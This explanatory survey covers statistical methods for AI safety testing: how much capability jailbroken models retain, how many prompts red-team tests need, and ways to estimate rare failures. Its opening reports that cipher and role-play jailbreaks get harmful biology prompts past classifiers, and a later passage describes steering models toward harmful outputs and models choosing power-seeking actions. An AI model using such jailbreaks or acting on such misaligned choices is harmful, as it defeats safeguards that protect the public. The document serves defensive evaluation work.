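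Newer models seem to lose much less capability when jailbroken. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced red-teamers who had attacked real safeguards. Nineteen used ciphers, and the rest used methods such as role-play and hidden instructions. The researchers applied each jailbreak to five sets of biology and other science questions, tried ten ways of asking for the answer, and kept the best score.

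Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score across all the jailbreaks and question sets. Claude Opus 4.6, at maximum reasoning effort, lost only 7.7%. Even when jailbroken, it scored higher on every question set than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak. Stronger models lost less partly because they could decode ciphers that weaker ones couldn't.

Attacks differ widely around this average. Some complex ciphers still lower a model's score by about a third. But jailbreaks that an automated search had found to evade Anthropic's classifiers lowered Opus 4.6's score by only 2% at maximum effort. The same jailbreaks got 92% to 100% of a set of harmful biology prompts past the classifiers, depending on which of three models was answering.

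The loss also depends on the type of task. Across all the models, it averaged 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, which requires a lot of reasoning, and 12.0% on a biology set that mostly tests recall. In a preliminary test on a longer agentic task, a version of Opus 4.6 without safety training to refuse lost 40% on average under a subset of the jailbreaks. Multiple-choice questions may therefore understate the loss on the extended work a real attacker might need.

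The study is also limited because it covered one family of models and used harmless questions in place of harmful ones, and current classifiers block most of the jailbreaks it used. Keeping the best of ten ways of asking could overstate what an attacker would achieve, because an attacker who doesn't know the right answers can't easily tell which way is best.

Even so, the results are a good reason not to assume that a successful jailbreak produces a useless answer. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on jailbreaks reducing the quality of answers unless they have measured the loss for the specific model, attack and task. If a defense leaves attackers with only complex ciphers, the lower quality of the answers may still provide some protection, but that protection could shrink when the developer moves to a more capable model.

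## How many tests are needed to detect a small effect

Even with a perfect judge, a test can have too few prompts to show anything useful. Putting an upper limit on one system's failure rate takes far fewer prompts than showing that a defense has lowered that rate by a modest amount.

### Bounding one system's failure rate

Suppose a system fails on a share *p* of prompts, and testers send it *n* independent prompts. The chance that they see no failures is

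(1 − *p*)^*n*.

If this chance is below 5% for some value of *p*, a clean result rules out that value with 95% confidence. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the upper bound

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

According to the rule of three, if a system has no failures in n tests, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For zero failures in 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, the bound is 0.57%, or one failure in 174 prompts. One failure raises the bound to about 0.9%, and two raise it to about 1.2%.

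Passing every prompt in a test does not show that a system's true failure rate is close to zero. A system that fails on 0.1% of prompts would still pass every prompt in a 520-prompt test about 59% of the time. Testers would need 2,995 prompts to bring that chance below 5%.

The bound also applies only to prompts like those in the test. A test with zero failures on ordinary requests doesn't bound the failure rate under jailbreaks. If developers find a failure, repair it and rerun the same 520 prompts, they can't use the bound, because they designed the repair to pass those prompts.

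Testers also have to say whether they are counting prompts or responses. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. On four of 328 prompts, the model gave a response that was more harmful than a standard refusal. The 95% confidence interval for the share of such prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so readers can't calculate the failure rate per response, which is closer to what a user would experience.

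### Detecting a difference between two systems

Comparing two systems is harder because both measured rates contain random error. Let *p₀* and *p₁* be the failure rates without and with the defense, and suppose each system answers its own *n* prompts. The variance of the measured difference is

[*p₀*(1 − *p₀*) + *p₁*(1 − *p₁*)] / *n*,

and its square root is the standard error.

In a one-sided test at the 5% level, testers conclude that the defense helps if the measured difference is more than 1.645 standard errors above zero. An inert defense would pass by chance 5% of the time. The test's statistical power is the probability that it detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. For 80% power, the true difference has to be another 0.842 standard errors above the threshold, so that chance pulls the measured difference below the threshold only 20% of the time. The true difference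 must therefore equal about 2.487 standard errors. Squaring and rearranging gives

*n* = 6.18 × [*p₀*(1 − *p₀*) + *p₁*(1 − *p₁*)] / (*p₀* − *p₁*)².

Testers need 3,679 prompts per system to detect a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% with a one-sided test. A two-sided test, which can also detect a rise in the failure rate, needs about 4,670. The table shows how the number for a one-sided test changes with the failure rate and the size of the effect.

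| Failure rate without the defense | Prompts per system if the defense halves it | Prompts per system if the defense cuts it by 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 341 | 77 |
| 1% | 3,679 | 832 |
| 0.1% | 37,065 | 8,389 |

When failures are rare, the number of failures matters more than the number of prompts. To detect a defense that halves the failure rate, testers need enough prompts to expect about 37 failures without the defense. To detect a 90% cut, they need enough to expect between eight and nine.

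Small tests can also suggest effects that aren't there. In *Phantom Gains* (2026), a study of models trained on their own output, the refusal rate fell by ten percentage points in a test with ten prompts, but the fall did not hold up with 50 prompts. Even the larger test could reliably detect only changes of about 11 points or more, so the researchers did not conclude that the training was harmless. They reported that any change was probably smaller than that, though a smaller change could still matter in practice.

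### Kaur's audit of eight test suites

Kaur calculated the probability that each of eight well-known test suites would detect a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. None reached 80% power. The table compares Kaur's simulated power for four of the suites with the result from the formula above.

| Suite | Prompts | Power (Kaur's simulation) | Power (formula) | 95% upper bound after zero failures |
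|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 14.9% | 16% | 1.2% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 18.7% | 20% | 0.75% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 22.6% | 24% | 0.57% |
| SafetyBench (Chinese subset) | 2,100 | 59.3% | 59% | 0.14% |

Kaur works at a security company, which might have an interest in finding fault with existing tests, but the arithmetic is correct. The suites did better when failures were more common, and half of them had enough power to detect a drop in the failure rate from 8% to 4%.

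The audit compares the size of the suites, not their quality. Kaur assumed the same failure rates for all eight, so only the number of prompts differed. The suites also measure different things. The 250 XSTest prompts are harmless and test for false refusals, while SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. Kaur acknowledges both points but defends the comparison, arguing that developers cite all eight to support similar safety claims.

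A test suite too small to compare two systems can still put an upper bound on one system's failure rate. AdvBench would usually miss a drop from 1% to 0.5%, but if a system had no failures on it, that would rule out a failure rate of 1%.

### How far a clean result should change beliefs

Kaur argues that safety benchmarks are neither proof of safety nor close to worthless, and uses likelihood ratios to show how much a given result is worth. Suppose a system's failure rate is either *p* or half of *p*. After a clean result, testers should multiply the odds of the higher rate by

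[(1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*/2)]^*n*.

The table applies this to a test of 520 prompts. It assumes that testers start by giving the two rates equal probability.

| Higher rate | Lower rate | Probability of the higher rate after no failures | After one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 7% | 13% |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 44% | 61% |
| 0.01% | 0.005% | 49% | 66% |

In the first row, a clean result is strong evidence for the lower rate. Even a single failure favors the lower rate, because testers would expect about five failures at the higher rate. In the last row, a clean result is almost no evidence, because testers would expect no failures at either rate, and a single failure is much more informative. A clean result and a single failure are equally informative when the higher rate is about 0.13%.

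How much evidence a developer needs depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose a developer starts with even odds that the model is unsafe and thinks releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. A clean result would then have to cut the odds by a factor of 100. This takes 915 prompts if the higher rate is 1%, but 92,097 if it is 0.01%. With a budget of 100,000 prompts, a clean result cannot halve the odds when the higher rate is below about 14 failures per million. Kaur thinks developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks at such rates and look for other kinds of evidence.

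These results depend on which rates testers compare. If the alternative to a 0.1% failure rate were zero rather than 0.05%, a clean result would lower the probability of the 0.1% rate to 37% instead of 44%. The calculation also assumes independent prompts and a fixed rule for scoring answers. The failure rate depends partly on the test, so better attacks can provide much more evidence per attempt if they distinguish strong systems from weak ones.

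### Testing on trigger inputs

Raising the share of trigger inputs, called enrichment, is the most effective way to reduce the number of prompts a test needs. In the running example, one query in 100,000 is a trigger input, and the defense cuts the failure rate on these from 40% to 4%. The table gives the number of prompts the formula requires for different shares of trigger inputs.

| Trigger inputs in the test | Failure rate without the defense | Failure rate with it | Prompts per system |
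|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% (ordinary queries) | 0.0004% | 0.00004% | 2.1 million |
| 1% | 0.4% | 0.04% | 2,092 |
| 10% | 4% | 0.4% | 203 |
| 100% | 40% | 4% | 14 |

The formula is rough for samples as small as 14. An exact test needs about 20 trigger inputs per system.

Enrichment works so well because only about 21 of the 2.1 million ordinary queries would be trigger inputs. A judge that wrongly flagged 1% of safe answers would also report about 21,000 false failures per system, while the undefended system would produce only eight or nine real ones.

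However, the test no longer measures *q*, the share of trigger inputs in real use. Testers can learn that the defense prevents 90% of failures on trigger inputs, but not whether it prevents four failures per million queries or four per billion. To estimate the benefit per query, they have to estimate *q* separately, for example from a sample of real traffic. If that estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten, the estimated benefit could be too.

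The result also depends on which trigger inputs the testers choose. Twenty copies of one jailbreak would satisfy the formula but provide little evidence about other jailbreaks.

### Giving both systems the same prompts

Testers can also gain statistical power by sending the same prompts to both systems and comparing each pair of answers. Only discordant pairs, in which exactly one system fails, help show which system is better. McNemar's test, the standard method for such data, checks whether these pairs favor one system by more than chance would explain.

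Let *b* be the share of prompts on which only the undefended system fails, and *c* the share on which only the defended one fails. The difference in failure rates is *b* − *c*, and the number of shared prompts needed is approximately

*n* = 6.18 × [*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²] / (*b* − *c*)².

To detect a given difference between two systems, testers need fewer prompts when the systems disagree less often. In *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), two video-understanding methods answered the same 200 questions. On 35 of them, only one method was correct, and these split 18 to 17. With that much disagreement, a two-sided test would have needed a true difference of at least 8.3 percentage points to reach 80% power.

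Pairing works best when the defense prevents some failures and causes no new ones, and all other failures are perfectly reproducible. Every discordant pair then favors the defense. Five discordant pairs are enough for significance at the one-sided 5% level, because all five would favor a defense with no effect only one time in 32. If the failure rate falls from 1% to 0.5%, one prompt in 200 produces a discordant pair. Testers then need about 1,350 shared prompts for an 80% chance of seeing at least five, compared with the 1,230 given by the approximate formula.

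The advantage shrinks as failures become less reproducible.

| Only the undefended system fails | Only the defended system fails | Shared prompts needed (formula) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0% | 1,230 |
| 0.75% | 0.25% | 2,467 |
| 0.995% | 0.495% | 3,679 |

In the last row, the two systems fail independently of each other, so pairing has no advantage over separate samples of the same size.

Real models fall between these extremes. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B answered each harmful prompt 20 times under different settings. A single answer matched the majority verdict for its prompt 92.5% of the time. The other 7.5% of answers could easily create more discordant pairs than a defense that prevents failures on 0.5% of prompts.

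Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, measured the gain from pairing on public tests of ability. Across 40 comparisons between models, an unpaired test needed a median of 2.15 times as many questions as a paired one, with a range of 1.33 to 5.39. The smaller suites in Kaur's audit would still be too small with pairing. Even in the best case, 520 prompts would produce only 2.6 discordant pairs on average, and the chance of getting at least five would be about 12%.

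### Measuring degrees of failure

A graded score, such as the share of failures among many answers to the same prompt, keeps information that a yes-or-no verdict discards. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates the noise in a test into two parts. Prediction noise arises because a model can answer the same question differently each time, and data noise comes from which questions the testers happened to choose. Averaging several answers to each question reduces prediction noise but not data noise.

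Wang found that when two models answered the same questions, most of the noise in the comparison usually came from prediction noise, the variation in a model's repeated answers to the same question. For typical models on HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, a difference would need to be about 11 percentage points to be significant in an unpaired comparison. Comparing the models question by question lowered this to about 8 points, and also averaging over repeated answers lowered it to between 2 and 4. Averaging helped because models often gave both right and wrong answers to the same question on these ability tests. It would help less in a safety test where each prompt either always works or never does.

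Testers can also grade how harmful each answer is. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) explains that the paired formula still works if testers replace the variance of the yes-or-no differences with the variance of the differences in score. If *δ* is the average fall in the score and *σ* is the standard deviation of the change from prompt to prompt, the number of shared prompts is

*n* = 6.18 × *σ*² / *δ*².

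The earlier example used a list of 20 dangerous details with a cutoff of eight. If a defense lowers the average from 16 details to 14, and the change varies between prompts with a standard deviation of five, the formula gives 39 prompts. A yes-or-no test could need thousands, because most answers would still be above the cutoff.

Some evidence suggests that graded scores help in practice. *Signal and Noise* (2025) replaced right-or-wrong scoring with a continuous measure of the probability a model assigns to the correct answer. On most benchmarks, this made differences between models easier to distinguish from noise. The signal-to-noise ratio rose from 1.2 to 7.0 on a set of math problems and from 2.0 to 41.8 on a set of coding problems.

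The graded score may not measure what the developer cares about. A fall from 16 details to 14 may be easy to detect but useless if 14 are enough to build the weapon. Testers also have to estimate *σ* in a pilot study before choosing a sample size, because it differs from one score to another.

### When prompts are not independent

Every formula so far assumes independent prompts, but testers often make many prompts from one template or send each prompt several times. If a model fails on one version, it will probably fail on similar ones, so 100 variations of one prompt give less information than 100 unrelated prompts.

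Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as the actual variance of an estimate divided by the variance it would have if the observations were independent. For groups of *m* prompts, it is approximately

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*,

where *ρ* is the share of the total variance that lies between groups. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

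Even a weak correlation within groups matters when the groups are large. If AdvBench consisted of groups of 25 similar prompts with a *ρ* of 0.1, the design effect would be 3.4, and its 520 prompts would provide about as much information as 153 independent ones. With no failures observed, the upper bound on the failure rate would rise from 0.57% to roughly 1.9%. Kaur recommends a model that accounts for the groups directly, because putting the effective sample size into the exact formula gives only an approximation.

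*DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, is an extreme example. Its developers generated about 45 questions from each rule, and *ρ* was about 0.9. The design effect was about 40, so thousands of questions gave about as much information as 130 independent ones. Accounting for this raised the margin of error on a typical score from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points, and the benchmark could no longer separate the three leading models.

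Repeating prompts provides less information than using new ones for some comparisons, but it can help when the comparison is paired. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), four models each answered the same 120 prompts five times. The 2,400 answers provided only about as much information as 407 independent answers for comparing groups of prompts. The repetition helped when comparing models, because differences in prompt difficulty canceled out.

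Group effects cancel only if the gap between the systems is similar across groups. Kotawala found two models whose gap on a broad knowledge test came mainly from certain subjects. If the questions were independent, 432 would seem to be enough to detect the gap. Correcting for their grouping into 14 subjects raised the number to 13,621, more than the test contained.

The same problem is likely in tests of defenses, because a defense may stop one type of attack completely and do nothing against another. Suppose a test applies ten attacks to 200 requests each, and *ρ* for the difference between the systems is 0.1 within each attack. The design effect is 20.9, so the 2,000 pairs provide about as much information as 96 independent pairs. More requests per attack would barely increase that number, so a much more precise estimate requires more kinds of attack.

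A published power calculation can overstate a study's ability to detect small effects, even before any correction for groups of related scenarios. In *Capable but Careless*, Goel and Gurevych (2026) tested whether AI agents leak private information, using 117 scenarios developed from 28 starting ideas. They report that the study could detect a difference of 11.7 percentage points with 80% power. That figure fits a comparison with a fixed, known rate, but for two separate samples of 117, the detectable difference would be about 16 points. Using the same scenarios for every agent would reduce it, while the shared starting ideas could increase it. Their main findings probably hold either way, because the differences they emphasize range from 25 to 84 points.

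A bootstrap can account for grouping without a formula. It repeatedly draws new samples from the test data and measures how much the result varies. Weng and colleagues drew whole items with all their verdicts, because drawing single verdicts would have made the confidence intervals too narrow. Testers who want to generalize to new attacks should draw whole attack families.

### Many comparisons and early stopping

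A 5% false-positive rate applies to one planned comparison. If a developer tries 20 versions of a defense that does nothing, the chance that at least one appears to work is about 64%, assuming independent tests. The chance of a false positive can rise in the same way when testers look at many hazards and report the one with the best result.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons. For 11 hazards, the threshold becomes 0.45%, and detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% in any one hazard would take about 7,100 prompts per system instead of 3,679. Kotawala calculates that correcting for 40 comparisons multiplies the required sample by 2.11. A developer who only wants to know whether the best version works can instead test that version once on fresh prompts.

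It helps to decide in advance how large an effect matters. Before running their study, Weng and colleagues set a threshold of five percentage points for the effect of rewording a judge's instructions. They calculated that they would need about 185 items to detect an effect of that size and 477 to detect one of three points.

Checking the results repeatedly also raises the false-positive rate. If testers look at the data five times and stop as soon as an ordinary 5% test is significant, the rate is about 14%. They can avoid this by fixing the number of prompts in advance or by using a method that allows for repeated checks.

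One such method uses an e-value, which *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) describes as the winnings of a gambler who bets against the hypothesis of no effect, in a game that is fair if that hypothesis is true. In a paired test, the gambler could start with $1 and repeatedly bet half the current total that the next discordant pair will favor the defense. Each win multiplies the total by 1.5, and each loss halves it. If the defense does nothing, the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most one in 20. Testers can check the total after every pair and stop when it reaches $20, which takes eight wins in a row, or more wins if there are any losses.

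On one large benchmark, Kotawala found that an anytime-valid test, which lets testers stop at any point, needed 2.15 times as many questions as a test with a fixed sample size. It may still be worthwhile in red-teaming, where testers rarely know in advance how long they will search. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) extends the approach to testers who choose each input in light of earlier results, which an ordinary significance test does not allow for.

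### The limit from software reliability

Engineers faced the same problem long before language models, because some safety-critical systems had to fail less than once per billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this through testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. Running 1,000 copies at once would still take about 342 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, argued that the reliability required of critical software is often too high to demonstrate. A program might meet the requirement, but no feasible test could distinguish it from one that fails a thousand times as often.

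This is a reason not to rely on testing alone for extreme requirements, but testing remains useful for less demanding ones. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at its most demanding safety level, while recognizing that such testing can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

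AI developers can run millions of queries in parallel, so they can test for lower failure rates than engineers who had to accumulate hours of operation. But AI systems are also used on a larger scale. Three million queries without a failure would bound the failure rate at one per million, which would still allow 1,000 failures in a billion queries. To support a claim of fewer than one failure per billion, developers would need three billion queries without a failure, a judge that missed almost no failures, and users who behaved the same way after release as in testing. For rates that low, they need indirect methods, such as extrapolating from more common failures.

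## Estimating failures too rare to sample in ordinary use

Some failures are so rare that even a test with millions of ordinary queries would probably miss them. If no attacker causes them, their probability stays roughly fixed, and testers can estimate it indirectly. For example, testers can sample dangerous cases more often and correct for the oversampling, estimate the probability of a severe failure in stages, or extrapolate from failure probabilities they can measure. These methods work less well for attacks, because attackers change their inputs when a defense changes.

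### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, testers draw extra samples from cases where failures are likely, then weight each sample to undo the distortion. Let *r*(*x*) be the probability of input *x* in real use and *t*(*x*) its probability in the test. Testers estimate the failure rate in real use by averaging

[*r*(*x*) / *t*(*x*)] × *F*(*x*)

over the test inputs, where *F*(*x*) is 1 if the system fails on *x* and 0 otherwise.

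In the running example, one query in 100,000 is a trigger input, and a defense cuts the failure rate on these from 40% to 4%. Suppose testers send 1,000 queries, half of them trigger inputs. Trigger inputs are then 50,000 times as common as in real use, so each gets a weight of 1/50,000. Without the defense, the system fails on about 200 of the 500 trigger inputs, which gives an estimate of four failures per million queries. With the defense, it fails on about 20, which gives 0.4 per million. Ordinary sampling would need about two million queries per system to detect the difference.

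The weights also magnify some of the judge's mistakes. Ordinary queries are underrepresented in this test, so each has a weight of about two. If the judge wrongly flagged the answer to one ordinary query, the estimated failure rate would rise by 0.2 percentage points, 500 times the true rate. Evaluators should therefore check every flagged answer with a large weight.

In *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, tested importance sampling on small language models with one, two or four layers. The task was to estimate how often a model predicts a particular next token when its inputs are drawn from a known distribution, such as strings of random hexadecimal digits. The true probabilities, which ARC measured with far more samples, were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method was limited to the computing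 power needed for about 65,000 model runs, so ordinary sampling would usually not have produced the token even once.

ARC compared two ways of choosing inputs. One treats each position in the input separately and favors tokens that tend to push the model toward the target. The other takes a random walk through complete inputs and favors those that score highly, so it can find tokens that matter only in combination. The first worked better on smaller models and the second on larger ones, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in larger models.

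Both did better than activation extrapolation, in which researchers fit a probability distribution to the model's internal activity and calculate how much of that distribution would produce the target. But activation extrapolation can give an estimate even when nobody can find an input that causes the failure. ARC gives the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code computed from its input. Finding an input with a particular hash is practically impossible, yet treating the hashes as random gives a good estimate of how often each one appears. Importance sampling would return zero here, so an estimate of zero may mean only that the sampler didn't find the failure.

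These failures were much simpler than the ones developers worry about. ARC points out that a filter could easily block a single dangerous token, while real failures are more likely to involve long answers or a series of actions.

### Sampling from an unsafe copy of the model

Importance sampling can also estimate how often a model fails on a single prompt that it usually refuses. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 plainly harmful requests to five small open models. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 74% of the requests at least once in 10,000 samples.

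Sampling 10,000 answers to every prompt is expensive, so Angell and colleagues use a deliberately unsafe copy of the model:

1. They run the model on safe and unsafe examples and calculate the average difference in its internal activity.
2. They add a multiple of this difference to the model's activity while it writes, which makes harmful answers more common. This is called activation steering.
3. They sample answers from the steered copy, and a judge labels each one as harmful or not.
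4. They weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to write it, compared with the copy.

If *P*(*x*) is the original model's probability of writing answer *x*, *U*(*x*) is the copy's, and *h*(*x*) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, the estimate from *k* answers is

(1/*k*) × Σ [*P*(*xᵢ*) / *U*(*xᵢ*)] × *h*(*xᵢ*).

Anyone with access to the model's weights can easily calculate both probabilities, because a language model assigns a probability to every token it writes. The copy must also be able to write any harmful answer the original could write. Angell and colleagues ensure this by mixing the copy's word choices with the original's, or by switching back to the original after the first few tokens.

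Weak steering produces few harmful answers, but strong steering produces ones that the original model would almost never write. Angell and colleagues therefore used a tenth of the requests to choose the steering settings.

Importance sampling estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The tests also included leading but harmless questions that might prompt a model to flatter the user or make something up, behaviors that are closer to natural failures. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was largest for the rarer behavior.

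Much smaller estimates are harder to trust. Angell and colleagues checked the method against 10,000 ordinary answers per request and left out requests where none of those answers failed. The check therefore can't confirm very low figures, such as one estimate of five in a trillion.

An estimate for one prompt may also be a poor guide to similar prompts. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to get past refusals. For one request, the estimated probability that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording.

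### When a defense moves the failures

Importance sampling can give a misleading comparison if testers aim the sampler at the undefended system's failures. Suppose one in 10,000 of a model's answers is harmful in way A. Retraining cuts this to one in a million but introduces answers that are harmful in way B, at a rate of one in 20,000. The true failure rate has fallen by about half.

If the testers reuse their old sampler, which produces type B answers only once in a million samples, nearly every test of 1,000 samples would contain none, and they would conclude that the defense prevents 99% of failures. About one test in 1,000 would include a type B answer with a weight of 50, which would raise the estimated failure rate to about 5%. The method is unbiased, meaning that the average over many tests would be correct, but almost every individual test would be badly wrong.

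To reduce this risk, testers can build a second sampler for the defended model and test both models with a mixture of the two samplers. They can also add some ordinary samples from each model, though these will reveal only fairly common new failures.

A filter that only blocks finished answers is easier to test because it doesn't change what the model writes. Testers can reuse the same answers and weights, and count the harmful answers that get past the filter. But a steered copy may write mostly blatantly harmful answers that the filter blocks, and rarely write the subtle ones that get past it.

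### Simulating increasingly severe events

Sequential simulation breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. If *E₁*, *E₂*, …, *Eₘ* are increasingly severe events, each of which can happen only if the previous one does, the probability of the most severe event is

*P*(*E₁*) × *P*(*E₂* | *E₁*) × … × *P*(*Eₘ* | *Eₘ₋₁*).

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, use this idea in a method called RareTrap. It requires only the ability to send prompts and read answers, so it also works on closed models. They studied two failures that waste computing power, extremely long answers and endless repetition. For long answers, the procedure is roughly as follows:

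1. Send 1,000 random prompts and measure the length of each answer.
2. Set a threshold that the longest 10% of answers reach, and keep the 100 prompts that produced them.
3. Make small random changes to these prompts to create 900 more, rejecting any change that brings the answer below the threshold.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with higher thresholds until at least 10% of the answers reach the target length.

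If *m* − 1 thresholds come before the target and *n* of the last *N* answers reach it, the estimated probability is

0.1^(*m* − 1) × *n*/*N*.

The table shows how this worked for Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium reasoning effort, with a target of 6,000 tokens. The last percentage follows from the published estimate.

| Stage | Length to reach (tokens) | Share of answers that reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 492 | 10% |
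| 2 | 1,022 | 10% |
| 3 | 2,243 | 10% |
| 4 | 6,000 | 23.3% |

Multiplying the four shares gives 0.0233%, or about one prompt in 4,300. The procedure used 3,700 answers, and its last stage alone contained more than 200 such failures. An ordinary sample of 3,700 answers would contain fewer than one on average.

However, RareTrap estimates the failure rate on strings of about 40 tokens that it builds from random numbers and the vocabulary of a small language model. These strings look little like what users write, so the result is not the failure rate in real use. Changing the small model can also change the result greatly. The estimated chance that Qwen3.8-27B would fall into severe repetition was 5% with one small model and 0.09% with another. Eshra and colleagues therefore recommend RareTrap for comparing systems on the same set of possible prompts.

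They checked four of their estimates against ordinary sampling, running RareTrap five times for each. The five-run averages all fell within the 95% confidence intervals from ordinary sampling. They did not check estimates for events much rarer than these.

RareTrap could compare a complete system with and without a defense, although Eshra and colleagues did not try this. Testers would need to use the same prompt source and definition of a severe failure for both systems, but run the whole procedure separately on each. Reusing the final prompts from the undefended system would mostly test whether the defense stops that system's failures.

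The Claude results show how a defense can change which prompts matter. A safety filter blocked 73% of the random prompts in the first stage. Because a blocked prompt can't produce a long answer, the procedure gradually moved toward prompts that got past the filter, which a fixed list of prompts could not do. By the fourth stage, the filter blocked only about 30% of prompts.

The method needs milder failures that lead toward severe ones, and a defense may remove the milder ones. Suppose a defense keeps nearly every answer short, but one prompt in 100,000 still causes an endless loop. The first 1,000 prompts would almost certainly not include it, and slightly longer answers might not help locate it. RareTrap could then greatly underestimate the failure rate. A positive control with a known rare gap would help testers check for this.

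### Extrapolating from the worst queries

Jones and colleagues use a small test to forecast failures across a much larger number of queries. For each query, they estimate an elicitation probability, which is the chance that a single answer shows the unwanted behavior. These probabilities vary between queries even if no answer in the test fails, and the highest ones tend to rise predictably as the number of queries grows.

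For a query with elicitation probability *p*, Jones and colleagues calculate the score

*s* = −ln(−ln *p*).

Let *S*(*s*) be the share of queries with a score above *s*. Among the highest scores, a result from the statistics of extreme events suggests that

ln *S*(*s*) ≈ *as* + *b*.

They fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting *S*(*s*) to 1/*n* gives the score that about one query in *n* exceeds,

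*sₙ* = −(ln *n* + *b*) / *a*,

and reversing the first formula turns it back into a probability,

*pₙ* = exp(−exp(−*sₙ*)).

If the forecast probability for the worst of *n* queries is 10^(−*k*), each tenfold increase in *n* multiplies *k* by a constant factor less than one.

A defense can change this factor as well as the starting point. In the invented example below, *k* shrinks by 25% with each tenfold increase for the undefended system and by 40% for the defended one. The first two rows are test results, and the others are forecasts.

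| Number of queries | Failure probability of the worst query, no defense | Failure probability of the worst query, with defense |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1 trillion |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 16 million |
| 10,000 | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 21,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 2,400 | 1 in 390 |
| 1 million | 1 in 340 | 1 in 36 |

The defended system looks much safer in the test but does worse at scale. This could happen if the defense worked well on most queries but made the model less reliable on a few unusual ones. Testers should therefore fit the line separately for each system instead of assuming that an improvement in the test will stay the same size at scale.

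Jones and colleagues tested their method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all combinations of test size and forecast size, 72% of the forecasts were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

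The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If 72% of the same forecasts were within one order of magnitude, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000.

The method did better on a task with no attacker. Jones and colleagues wrote 100,000 sets of instructions for AI assistants in areas such as sales and medicine, and measured how often each led the model to choose a misaligned action, such as seeking power, on multiple-choice questions. The forecasts of the highest probability were off by five percentage points on average. On questions where no instructions in the test had raised the probability above 50%, the average error was 14 points.

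These errors make it hard to measure the benefit of a defense. If each forecast can be wrong by a factor of ten, a defense that prevents 90% of failures could look useless, or even harmful. Using the same queries with and without the defense may cancel out some of the errors, but Jones and colleagues did not test this.

The forecast also can't account for a weakness that didn't affect the test scores. If a defense fails completely on one query in a million, the ten highest scores among 1,000 queries will probably come from queries that the defense handles well, so a line fitted to those scores would not predict the rare failure.

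Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because counting every possible harmful answer would have taken too much computation. Importance sampling reduces the computation needed to estimate the probability of any harmful answer. Angell and colleagues combined the two approaches by estimating failure probabilities for 30% of their reworded requests and using those estimates to predict the worst case among the other 70%. The predictions were close to the true values.

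### OpenAI's deployment simulation

The methods above often use artificial queries. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI has tried to predict failure rates in real use by replaying real conversations. The researchers took recent ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying information, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next response. An automated judge checked the responses for 20 kinds of misbehavior, including hateful content and lying about tool use. The share of responses with each kind of misbehavior was the predicted rate for the new model.

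The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four versions of GPT-5 between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues fixed their predictions before looking at the outcomes, although they had improved the simulation after the model's release. They made the predictions for earlier models retrospectively.

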